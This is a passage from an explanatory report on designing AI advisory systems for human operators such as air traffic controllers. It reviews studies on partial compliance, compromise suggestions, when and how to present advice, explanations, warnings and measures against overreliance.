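Another approach is to list the solutions that pass every safety check, discard those that differ too much from what the operator usually does, and propose the best of the rest. This assumes that people accept small changes more readily. For example, a doctor who usually prescribes 20 milligrams might accept a suggestion of 25 but refuse 40. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider the assumption plausible for decisions such as drug doses, and they extend their model to give each possible suggestion its own probability of use.

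The order of the steps matters because if the system first narrowed the search to the right turns our controller likes, every remaining candidate might send A towards C. The designer also needs a sensible measure of closeness. In the Swedish consistency study, some controllers varied which aircraft they turned but always had one pass behind the other. Such a controller may see turning B behind A as closer to her usual method than turning A in front of B, even if she normally turns A.

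The main drawback of searching only near the operator's habit is that the best solution may be far away, with nothing much better than the habit in between. The search will then keep returning small improvements. A designer can check for this by running an unrestricted search on past cases and comparing the savings. If the restricted search achieves most of the savings of the unrestricted one, there is little reason to ask operators for a larger change.

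### Allowing for advice that people follow only in part

The formula at the start of this section assumes that an operator who ignores the advice does no worse than before. This can fail when one decision leads to another. Suppose the advisor proposes a two-step plan, a small turn now and a second instruction two minutes later. Both steps together save 10 units. If the controller makes the small turn and then goes back to her usual routine, she has to make an awkward late correction that costs 20. If she ignores the first step, she handles the conflict as usual and gains nothing. When she follows each step with probability θ, the expected gain is

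θ × [θ × 10 − (1 − θ) × 20] = θ × (30θ − 20)

At θ = 0.8 the plan gains 3.2 units. At θ = 0.5 it loses 2.5, so she would be better off without the advice. The plan helps only if she follows each step more than two-thirds of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse this problem in general. They treat what the operator actually does as a mixture:

actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour

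Their method searches for the recommendations that give the best results when the operator follows each one with probability θ and otherwise takes their usual action. Standard methods assume that θ is 1. The calculation is hardly more difficult than usual, because the planner replaces the effect of each action with the effect of recommending it and then solves the problem with ordinary methods.

They prove that advice that ignores partial compliance can do worse than no advice, with no limit on how much worse. Their own recommendations can never do worse than the status quo, because the method can always recommend what the operator already does. In the two-step example, it would do so whenever θ is below two-thirds. Repeating the operator's habit is then sensible but gains nothing, and the designer would do better to find out why she abandons the plan halfway.

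The benefit of allowing for partial compliance depends on the operator's habit. In a simulation of machine maintenance, the standard advice was to repair a machine once it was fairly worn. When the operator's habit was never to repair, this advice returned up to 13.3% less than advice that allowed for partial compliance. In a simplified medical example, the largest loss was 6.5% when the doctor habitually gave a low dose, about 1% when the habit was a medium dose, and almost nothing when it was a high dose. Both simulations assume a known habit and a fixed θ. If θ is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for its lowest plausible value gives the best guaranteed result.

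They also identify a case in which compliance should not affect the advice. If decisions don't affect one another, as with patients who arrive independently, and operators are equally likely to follow any suggestion, the best advice is the best action. A compromise makes sense only if operators are more willing to use it, or if partly following the better plan does harm. A vendor whose system suggests compromises should be able to show which of these reasons applies.

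### Teaching one short rule at a time

Bastani and colleagues gave people a single rule to work into their own strategy, instead of a suggestion for each decision. They first had a computer learn to perform a task optimally. For each candidate rule of the form "if this is the situation, do that", they then went through records of how people had performed the task and calculated

value of the rule = average total of [Q(situation, action under the rule) − Q(situation, action the person took)]

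Q is the expected result of taking an action and then acting perfectly. The sum runs over all the decisions in a record, and the average is over records. A rule scores highly if it corrects mistakes that people often make and that make their results much worse. The score assumes perfect play after each action, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn about this kind of assumption, so the researchers needed an experiment to show that the rules help real people.

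Participants managed a virtual kitchen in which three workers chopped, cooked and plated four burgers. After two rounds the chef left, and participants had only a sous-chef and a server for the next four rounds. In this harder version, 1,011 people received one of three tips or none. The algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice. This seemed wrong to many people, because the server cooks slowly and they had just learned not to let her cook. Earlier players' favourite tip was that the server should cook once. The third tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, came from a simpler algorithm that looked for actions that are common in the optimal strategy, whether or not they matter much.

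Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* reports that only 24–48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, depending on the round, while 83–88% followed the players' tip. Yet 19% of those who saw the algorithm's tip reached the best possible time of 34 steps in the final round, compared with less than 1% in every other group. They averaged 37.1 steps, significantly better than any other group. People without a tip needed four rounds to match this group's first-round performance. The third tip made people slower than having no tip, even though it was part of the optimal strategy.

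Unlike in the invented example, the less popular suggestion won here because it was so much better. The players' tip to have the server cook once changed little, because people who received no tip did this about as often as those who were told to. The probability of use in the formula should therefore count only the use that the advice causes.

Getting used to one burger from the server also didn't lead people to move on to two. Only the group with the algorithm's tip gave up the one-burger strategy over time, and that group discovered other parts of the optimal strategy, including one that no tip had mentioned. A designer who starts with small changes should therefore plan the next suggestion rather than wait for operators to find it themselves.

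### Why people rejected a tip that worked

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 people who received the algorithm's tip. Some treated it as a rule they had to obey, some as a hint about the general direction, some as an experiment, and many ignored it at first. The most common obstacles were that the tip seemed counterintuitive, that people could not work out how to fit it into their plan, and that their first attempt went badly. A follow-up study linked the same three obstacles to people's intention to use tips.

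Two participants show how the first attempt at following a tip can affect whether a player keeps using it. One had the server cook only once in the first two rounds after the chef left, and took 38 steps each time. This player then tried the tip and finished in 34 steps in each of the next two rounds. The other tried the tip in the second round after the chef left, took 40 steps, up from 38, and went back to having the server cook only once. The tip was just as good for both players, but the second had not found the rest of the strategy it depends on.

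Distrust was therefore only part of the problem. A few people did not know whether chopping counted as cooking, or lost track of how often the server had cooked. A clearer tip or an on-screen counter might have helped them, but more persuasive advice would not have. People who rejected the tip sometimes still benefited, because it made them notice an option that they tried later when they were stuck. A trial that records only whether people accept a tip immediately would miss this benefit.

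The kitchen was an easy place to experiment because each round gave an immediate score and a bad one cost at most a small bonus. Our controller cannot test an odd-looking turn with real passengers aboard, so she should first try such a rule in a simulator, with enough repetitions to get past a poor first attempt.

### Strong advice that a weaker partner can carry through

Chess players who take a move from a strong computer program often cannot follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set out to build programs that play well but leave positions a weaker partner can handle.

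In one of their tests, each team had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them played. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players of modest skill. One team's strong partner was Leela, a superhuman program that plays as if it will make every move itself. The other team's strong partner looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and allowed for who might be playing by then. It used a model of the weak players to predict their moves, then chose the move with the best average prospects.

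The team with the second program won 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half a point, although that program scored only 14% against Leela when neither had a partner. Its moves gave away 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela's, but they led its weak partner to give away 0.84 points less than Leela's partner did.

Some of this advantage would not carry over to advice, because the program also set traps for the other team's weak player, and an air traffic controller has no opponent. In a second game, where the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak one chose the move, the most successful program made its own partner play slightly worse and won by causing more errors on the other team. The 66.5% score therefore overstates how much such a program helps its partner.

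In the second game, Hamade and colleagues also let the weak player choose every move, which is equivalent to having a perfect matching advisor, a strong partner who always agrees. This setup scored 40% against a team that received ordinary advice from Leela, so even advice that ignores the partner's limits was better than constant agreement.

The approach needs a reasonable model of the partner. In one test, the partners were models of 23 individual players, and the program predicted their moves using only a generic model of players at a similar level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. Programs built for Maia failed with an equally weak partner that played in a very different style. No humans took part, so the results show only that the idea works between programs.

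This suggests a better use for a personal model in an advisory system. The system can use the model to predict what the operator will do next, then choose a suggestion that still works if she does it. Suppose one plan for A and B saves more fuel but requires a precise second turn within 40 seconds, while another saves slightly less but stays safe if the controller is late. If the model shows that she is often busy with other traffic at that moment, the system should propose the second plan.

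### Learning unfamiliar strategies from superior systems

All of these methods work around the operator's resistance, but over time she may learn to use strategies that at first seemed alien. The largest body of evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move a superhuman program could find.

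The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a world champion. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, a game's first new move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points, so new moves were still slightly worse, but players had become much better at choosing them.

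Professionals did more than memorise the computer's answers. Their play also improved in the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

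Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, taught new ideas directly to experts. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that lead to a plan. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another program could learn to apply. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried again, and all four improved. In one position, most players would capture a pawn and keep attacking on one side of the board, while AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other.

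The study tested only four people and measured success by whether their moves matched AlphaZero's. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The selection method could still be useful elsewhere. A designer with a long list of possible improvements could start with those that a simple learning program can learn from a few examples and apply to new cases, because people may also find them easier to learn.

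The Go and chess players studied at leisure and were keen to improve. They did not have to decide within a minute whether to trust a strange suggestion. The evidence supports teaching unfamiliar strategies in training, so that operators recognise them when they come up at work. If that succeeds, operators will be more likely to use the best route, and there will be less reason to suggest a compromise.

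### Whether a compromise withholds the best answer

One objection to choosing advice partly for its popularity is that the operator is entitled to the best answer and can decide for herself whether to use it. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people about this trade-off by showing them two designs for an app that gives advice on catching a flight, investing for retirement, training for a race or living more healthily. In one version of the question, the first design gave its followers a 90% chance of reaching their goal, but only 15% of users would follow it. The second gave its followers a 15% chance, and 90% of users would follow it. Someone who followed neither had a 1% chance.

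Of the 817 people in the analysis, 80.5% preferred the advice aimed at the goal. The share was highest for catching a flight, at 89.6%, where arriving even slightly late can mean missing the plane. It was about 74% for racing and healthy living. The preference hardly depended on whether people answered as the app's developer, as its user or as a judge of what was more ethical. Many said that an app is responsible for the quality of its advice and users for whether they follow it. Those who disagreed mostly argued that it is better for many people to make some progress.

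The result is weaker support for the objection than it seems, because the two designs would have helped almost the same number of people. Including the 1% chance for those who ignore the advice, the share of users who reach their goal is

goal-directed: 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 14.4%

adoption-directed: 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 13.6%

In the other version of the question, with figures of 60% and 45%, the shares were 27.6% and 27.4%. Participants gave up nothing by choosing the goal-directed advice, so the study does not show what they would prefer if the compromise helped many more people. Dove and colleagues also excluded 444 people who misunderstood how the two probabilities were related, and only 65.9% of them preferred the goal-directed design.

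The preference also makes sense for someone who expects to follow whatever the app recommends. Her probability of use is 100%, so the best route gains 10 units and the compromise 6. Some participants explained their choice this way. A designer choosing one default for a whole control room cannot assume that every controller will follow the advice. The passengers who pay for wasted fuel have no say in whether a controller does, so they benefit more from a good suggestion that the controller uses than from a better one that the controller ignores.

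The objection is stronger when the system presents a compromise as the best solution it can find. The controller would wrongly conclude that her usual solution is nearly optimal, and she would have no reason to learn the better one. The system should therefore show what the compromise gives up and let her choose the best route instead. Dove and colleagues suggest letting users set which kind of advice they receive, or varying it according to how they respond. The designer should also keep offering the best route in a random share of suitable cases, because otherwise nobody will notice when operators have become ready for it.

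Compromise is acceptable only among solutions that are safe, however readily the controller would accept an unsafe one.

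## Presenting a suggestion that departs from the operator's habit

Once the system has a better suggestion, the designer has to decide when the controller sees it and what appears with it. Many measures that protect people from bad advice also make them reject good advice, and most take extra time or annoy users.

### Before or after the operator decides

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving the suggestion early, which spares the controller a second decision. If a suggestion of 10 degrees arrives after she has settled on her 20-degree turn, she has to reconsider, and she may not have time. The argument for waiting is that she then has to study the traffic and form her own judgement before she sees the suggestion, so if the two match, she can't be agreeing with the system out of deference.

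Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

The eight who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first did not take longer.

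The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment straight away followed it more. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. The gap almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent care. They also followed the AI more when it was wrong. On the findings least open to dispute, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right (against 94% in the other group) and 62% of the time when it was wrong (against 66%). Their overall accuracy was 91%, against 90% in the other group. Overall accuracy is not a sensitive measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 93%.

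The radiologists also said when they would want a colleague's opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's advice early wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the other group. When the AI also reported the finding, the figures were 1% and 3%. Seeing the advice early may therefore have made radiologists less inclined to check findings when the AI agreed with them, but the differences are small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

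Newer work is also divided on how much the order matters. Columbia DBMI reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that physicians did so especially when a language model's explanation came first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between cases where the AI gave its opinion first (85%) and cases where the clinician did (82%). Clinicians with traditional resources scored 75%. In both orders, the system then listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and commented on each point, which may have given clinicians who went first a better reason to reconsider than the radiologists had.

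A designer can also show advice only when people ask for it, or only when it contradicts their own answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested both. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When advice was available on request, they asked for it in about a quarter of cases and tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was no better than when advice was always visible.

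In the other experiment, 86 people gave a first answer and saw the AI's answer only if it differed. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all cases, against 2.1% when the advice was always visible, and rejected correct advice in 4.0%, against 5.6%. But in another 1.9% of cases, the person and the AI made the same mistake, so the person saw no advice, was not asked to decide again, and the error stood. Overall accuracy was 93.2% with this method and 92.3% with advice always visible, and the difference was again not significant. Shared errors would be far more common with a matching advisor.

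Early advice is more practical for a controller with a minute to act. The vendor can still collect first judgements in a simulator or in a random sample of quiet periods. A radiologist can record a first answer quickly, but the system then has to give her a good reason to look at the case again.

### Letting agreement settle the case

If a person and an AI judge a case separately, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, and an organisation can use it to decide which cases need more attention. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without the AI's influence.

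The researchers simulated the tree with ten existing datasets, which held over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They paired each unaided person with every other and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Where the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people did barely better than chance on that task, so they made poor tiebreakers.

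The tree's advantage comes from how it resolves disagreements. When the AI was right and contradicted someone, that person adopted its answer 34% of the time, but a second person who judged the case afresh chose the right answer 71% of the time. These cases made up 21% of the total, so the tree gained about 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 percentage points. When the AI was wrong and contradicted someone, that person kept the correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person chose it 47% of the time. These cases made up 13% of the total, so the tree lost about 0.13 × 33 = 4.3 percentage points.

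The comparison gives the tree one advantage, because the tree uses a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, while the advised people worked alone. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of working hours. A weak second person left people worse off than ordinary AI advice would have, while a strong one helped everybody, so the researchers suggest giving this role to senior staff.

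If all the errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is that of the AI. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person resolves correctly. Take the earlier example of 1,000 turns, with controllers who are right 70% of the time and an independent advisor who is right 85% of the time. The formula gives 0.595 + 0.0735 + 0.1785 = 0.847.

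It does not apply to an advisor that copies the first controller. An exact copy always agrees, so the second controller never sees a case and accuracy stays at 70%. The matching advisor in the earlier example, which repeated the first judgement 95% of the time, does no better:

| Of 1,000 cases | Independent advisor | Matching advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 595 | 665 |
| Agreed and wrong | 45 | 285 |
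| Sent to a second controller | 360 | 50 |
| Of these, finally right | 252 | 35 |
| Right in total | 847 | 700 |

With the matching advisor, the tree calls on a second controller in only 5% of cases, but 285 errors get through because the AI agrees with the first controller's mistake. A manager who saw only the 5% could conclude that the first controllers are doing well and that the tree needs little extra work. Before using the tree, an organisation should therefore count how often the first person and the AI make the same mistake. It should also send a random sample of agreed cases to a second person, so that it notices if the AI starts to copy the first.

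The tree suits diagnosis better than urgent traffic decisions, where a second controller may have no time to study the case. It also lets the second person overrule the first, so the organisation has to settle in advance which of them is responsible for the result.

### Explaining what the suggestion improves

A controller who sees only "turn A right 10 degrees" has to work out for herself why the system did not propose 20. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system which goes against an operator's preferences explain why its solution is better. For the crossing of A and B, the message could read:

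> I suggest turning A right 10° instead of 20° to shorten the detour by 3 miles. A would pass 7 miles from B instead of 10, leaving less room if the pilot turns late. C would stay at least 12 miles away.

The message names her usual choice, the gain and the cost. If C were in the way of a right turn, fuel would no longer matter, and the message should be shorter:

> Turn A left 20°. A right turn brings A within 3 miles of C.

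To write the first message, the system needs to predict her usual choice. A personal model can make that prediction, so the records that could have been used to build an advisor that matches her choices can instead help explain a better suggestion. MAHALO's results suggest that some controllers will reject the 10-degree turn once they read about the seven miles, but they will understand the suggestion they are rejecting.

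*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of this kind. In the study, 628 people chose the best of seven forms of exercise for invented characters with different goals, abilities and tastes. One model supplied the AI's choice, and a second, trained on other people's unaided answers, predicted what a typical person would choose. The program found how the two exercises differed, and a language model put the differences into words. For someone who wants to lose weight, for instance, running might be a better choice than pilates because it is better cardio exercise.

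Some participants saw this comparison before answering. Others answered first and then saw their own choice compared with the AI's. A third group saw an ordinary one-sided explanation that only justified the AI's choice. Everyone also did five similar tasks without help at the end:

| Group | Right with AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 32% |
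| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more when the AI's choice was compared with a prediction of their own than when they got a one-sided explanation. However, they did not make better decisions while they had the AI, and they followed wrong advice just as often. Another group saw the AI's choice compared with a random alternative and scored 41% afterwards, which was not clearly worse than the 47% in the group shown a predicted choice. It is therefore unclear how much an accurate prediction of the user's choice adds. The researchers think a personal model might help more than their model of the average person, but they did not test one.

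A limitation of the experiment for understanding overreliance is that the predicted choice was always wrong. When the AI was wrong too, people who saw that comparison had to weigh a bad exercise against an even worse one. A controller's usual turn, however, may be fine when the system proposes a bad one, and a comparison that includes the right answer might help her notice the system's error.

The results from the group that answered first give little support for that hope. These people followed wrong advice about as often as the others, even though their own answer could be right when the AI was wrong. Earlier studies found that people follow wrong advice less often once they have committed to an answer. Perhaps answering first made no difference here because the explanation was a direct argument against the answer they had just given. This group also felt less competent and less free to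 choose than people who saw the comparison before deciding.

Other recent evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to stop people following bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* found no clear pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong. In one experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score of how alike it rated the two faces. They asked in about an eighth of cases, and in those cases they followed the AI less, even when it was right. They may have asked mainly when they already doubted the answer, so the score itself may not have been the cause.

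As with the radiologists' heatmaps, much may depend on whether the operator can check the explanation. Our controller can see on the radar whether C is where the message puts it, but she can't check "our model rates this turn 92% optimal".

### Arguing the other side

An advisor can present evidence without recommending a choice. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three roles for an AI that helped people classify short news items as business, entertainment or politics. The recommender proposed a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the person's first answer and named an alternative, even when the AI agreed with that answer.

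In a pilot study, people sorted about 80% of the items correctly on their own. The 140 participants in the main experiment worked with an AI that was either 90% or 65% accurate, and the researchers told them which. The recommender produced the most accurate final answers when the AI was 90% accurate. When it was 65% accurate, the analyser did, though its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. A recommendation is the quickest way to pass on a good answer, so withholding one makes sense mainly when the advisor is less reliable than the user.

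Of the three roles, only the devil's advocate always challenges an answer that the AI agrees with. With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate and the analyser both improved final answers when the person and the AI had started out wrong. They also led to less overreliance than the recommender. However, the devil's advocate made people reject more good advice, as expected from an assistant that objects to everything. The analyser also did this with the better AI.

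These results are a starting point at best. Each group had just over 20 people, and the more accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so its overreliance figures depend on those two. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial better suited to measuring overreliance, in which 72 physicians saw recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained serious deliberate errors. However, so many errors may make people more suspicious than they would be at work.

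To avoid constant objections, a designer could have the system argue against the operator's choice only when a shared error would be serious. Our controller might see a counterargument only when the system has found a specific fact against her turn, such as C climbing towards A's level. Objections that add no new fact waste her time, and after a few she will probably stop reading them.

A second opinion from another AI is less useful if that AI tends to make the same errors as the first. The image-recognition programs that Steyvers and colleagues studied tended to share errors, and two advisors trained on one controller's record would share even more. A colleague who hasn't seen the first answer is a better choice, if one is available.

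### Warnings and forced pauses

The cheapest measure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. People classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were in the majority, an easy task. An AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same proportion of dark and light cells. The AI was then switched off, and people classified more images alone. The table gives the share of errors on images of the type that the AI got wrong:

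| Experiment | Group | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Warning but no AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that a one-sentence warning can cut these errors considerably. The third, which repeated the second with an extra group, found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned people still made eight times as many errors as those who worked alone.

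Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the AI's error rate is better than stating its accuracy, and that the warning in the third experiment reduced the errors people carried over after the AI was gone. Neither conclusion is secure. In the first experiment, the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. In the third, the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly either. The researchers rely on only the unwarned group being clearly worse than people who had never had the AI, but that comparison does not show that the warning worked.

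More than 80% of those who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors in its advice, and their average estimate of its error rate was close to the actual rate. But people who know that a system is wrong about one time in six still can't tell which advice is wrong. A warning about a particular weakness, such as "this model learned from conflicts between two aircraft and may miss a third aircraft", should be more useful to a controller, though these experiments did not test one. They also provide little evidence on whether warnings make people reject good advice, because most of the images with correct advice were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong.

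A forced pause is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people had to request advice or wait for a deliberately slow program. These measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved decisions, but they took more time. Buçinca and colleagues cite work in which people who had to decide before seeing advice followed wrong advice less but also liked the system less.

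In a trial reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults short problems designed to provoke well-known errors of judgement. One group had no AI, a second could open a chat, and a third had to send at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to chat, but with an assistant instructed to encourage reflection rather than give answers.

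The required chat with the ordinary assistant weakened three of the four errors. A large non-refundable payment for a worse meeting room raised the share of people who kept it by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 with it. One unlucky trip made people more likely to abandon the better of two taxi routes, but this effect fell from 32 points to 10 with AI. An arbitrary number shifted people's estimates of daily births in the United States much less with AI, perhaps because the assistant could supply the figure.

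The assistant strengthened the fourth error. People using it were more drawn to a magazine subscription when the magazine also offered a worse one at the same price. The assistant could recognise this trick and still recommend the subscription the trick was meant to sell. The value of an extra consultation step therefore depends on the quality of the advice.

The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost error, and it was less effective than the ordinary assistant on the taxi problem. It made people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Neither assistant improved people's answers when they later faced similar problems alone.

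The typical participant took six minutes without AI and nearly ten with a required chat. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 70% with the ordinary required chat and 65% with the reflective one. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more comfortable with AI, which makes the benefits less certain. Staff cannot leave a job as easily as participants can leave a study, but they can learn to type a meaningless message to get past the required chat.

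A pause of even ten seconds could be dangerous in busy traffic. Pauses are better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse and not urgent. The designer should also avoid requiring a written reason only when the operator rejects advice, because accepting it then takes less effort than rejecting it.

### Letting the operator change the suggestion

A controller who likes most of a suggestion should be able to change the rest instead of rejecting all of it. Cocchioni and colleagues argue that someone responsible for safety needs the authority to change a suggestion. Work by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that this freedom may also make the controller more willing to use the system.

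Limiting how far the operator can change a suggestion can preserve much of the improvement. Suppose the system proposes the eight-mile margin that assessors consider best, and our controller wants ten. If she can add only one mile, she ends up at nine, with a squared error of 1. If she rejects the suggestion and uses her own margin, the squared error is 4. If the system allowed no changes, she would have to accept its suggestion more than three-quarters of the time for her average squared error to be lower than with the adjustable version.

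The limit should apply only to the size of an adjustment. She must remain free to refuse the whole suggestion, because she may have information the system lacks. The system also has to test the altered version. If she widens the 10-degree turn to 20 degrees, the earlier check that A would stay clear of C no longer applies, and the screen should show a warning before she gives the instruction.

Controllers' changes to the suggestions are also useful evidence. If controllers keep adding a mile in windy weather, the system's model of late turns may be wrong. But a vendor who retrains the system on every change will gradually turn it back into a matching advisor, so someone should first check whether the changes improved traffic.

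### Choosing a measure

Since each measure addresses a different failure, a designer should first find out from a trial which one is occurring.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the operator decides | Good advice arrives too late to use | People tend to follow wrong advice more often |
| A first answer before any advice | Advice replaces the operator's own assessment | People seldom revise and find the advice less useful |
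| Advice only when it disagrees | Needless interruptions | Shared errors pass unnoticed |
| Separate judgements, with a second person for disagreements | Operators ignore correct advice | Extra staff; no gain if the AI copies the first person |
| Comparison with the operator's usual choice | The operator cannot see why a habit falls short | Has not reduced overreliance |
| Pros and cons without a verdict | People follow an unreliable advisor | Worse than a recommendation when the advisor is accurate |
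| Arguments against the operator's choice | False confirmation | People reject more good advice |
| Warning about errors | People assume the system is always right | Benefit varies between experiments |
| Required pause or consultation | Hasty decisions | Slow, unpopular and unsuitable for urgent work |
| Limited adjustment | The operator rejects a good suggestion over one detail | Loses part of the improvement; needs a new safety check |
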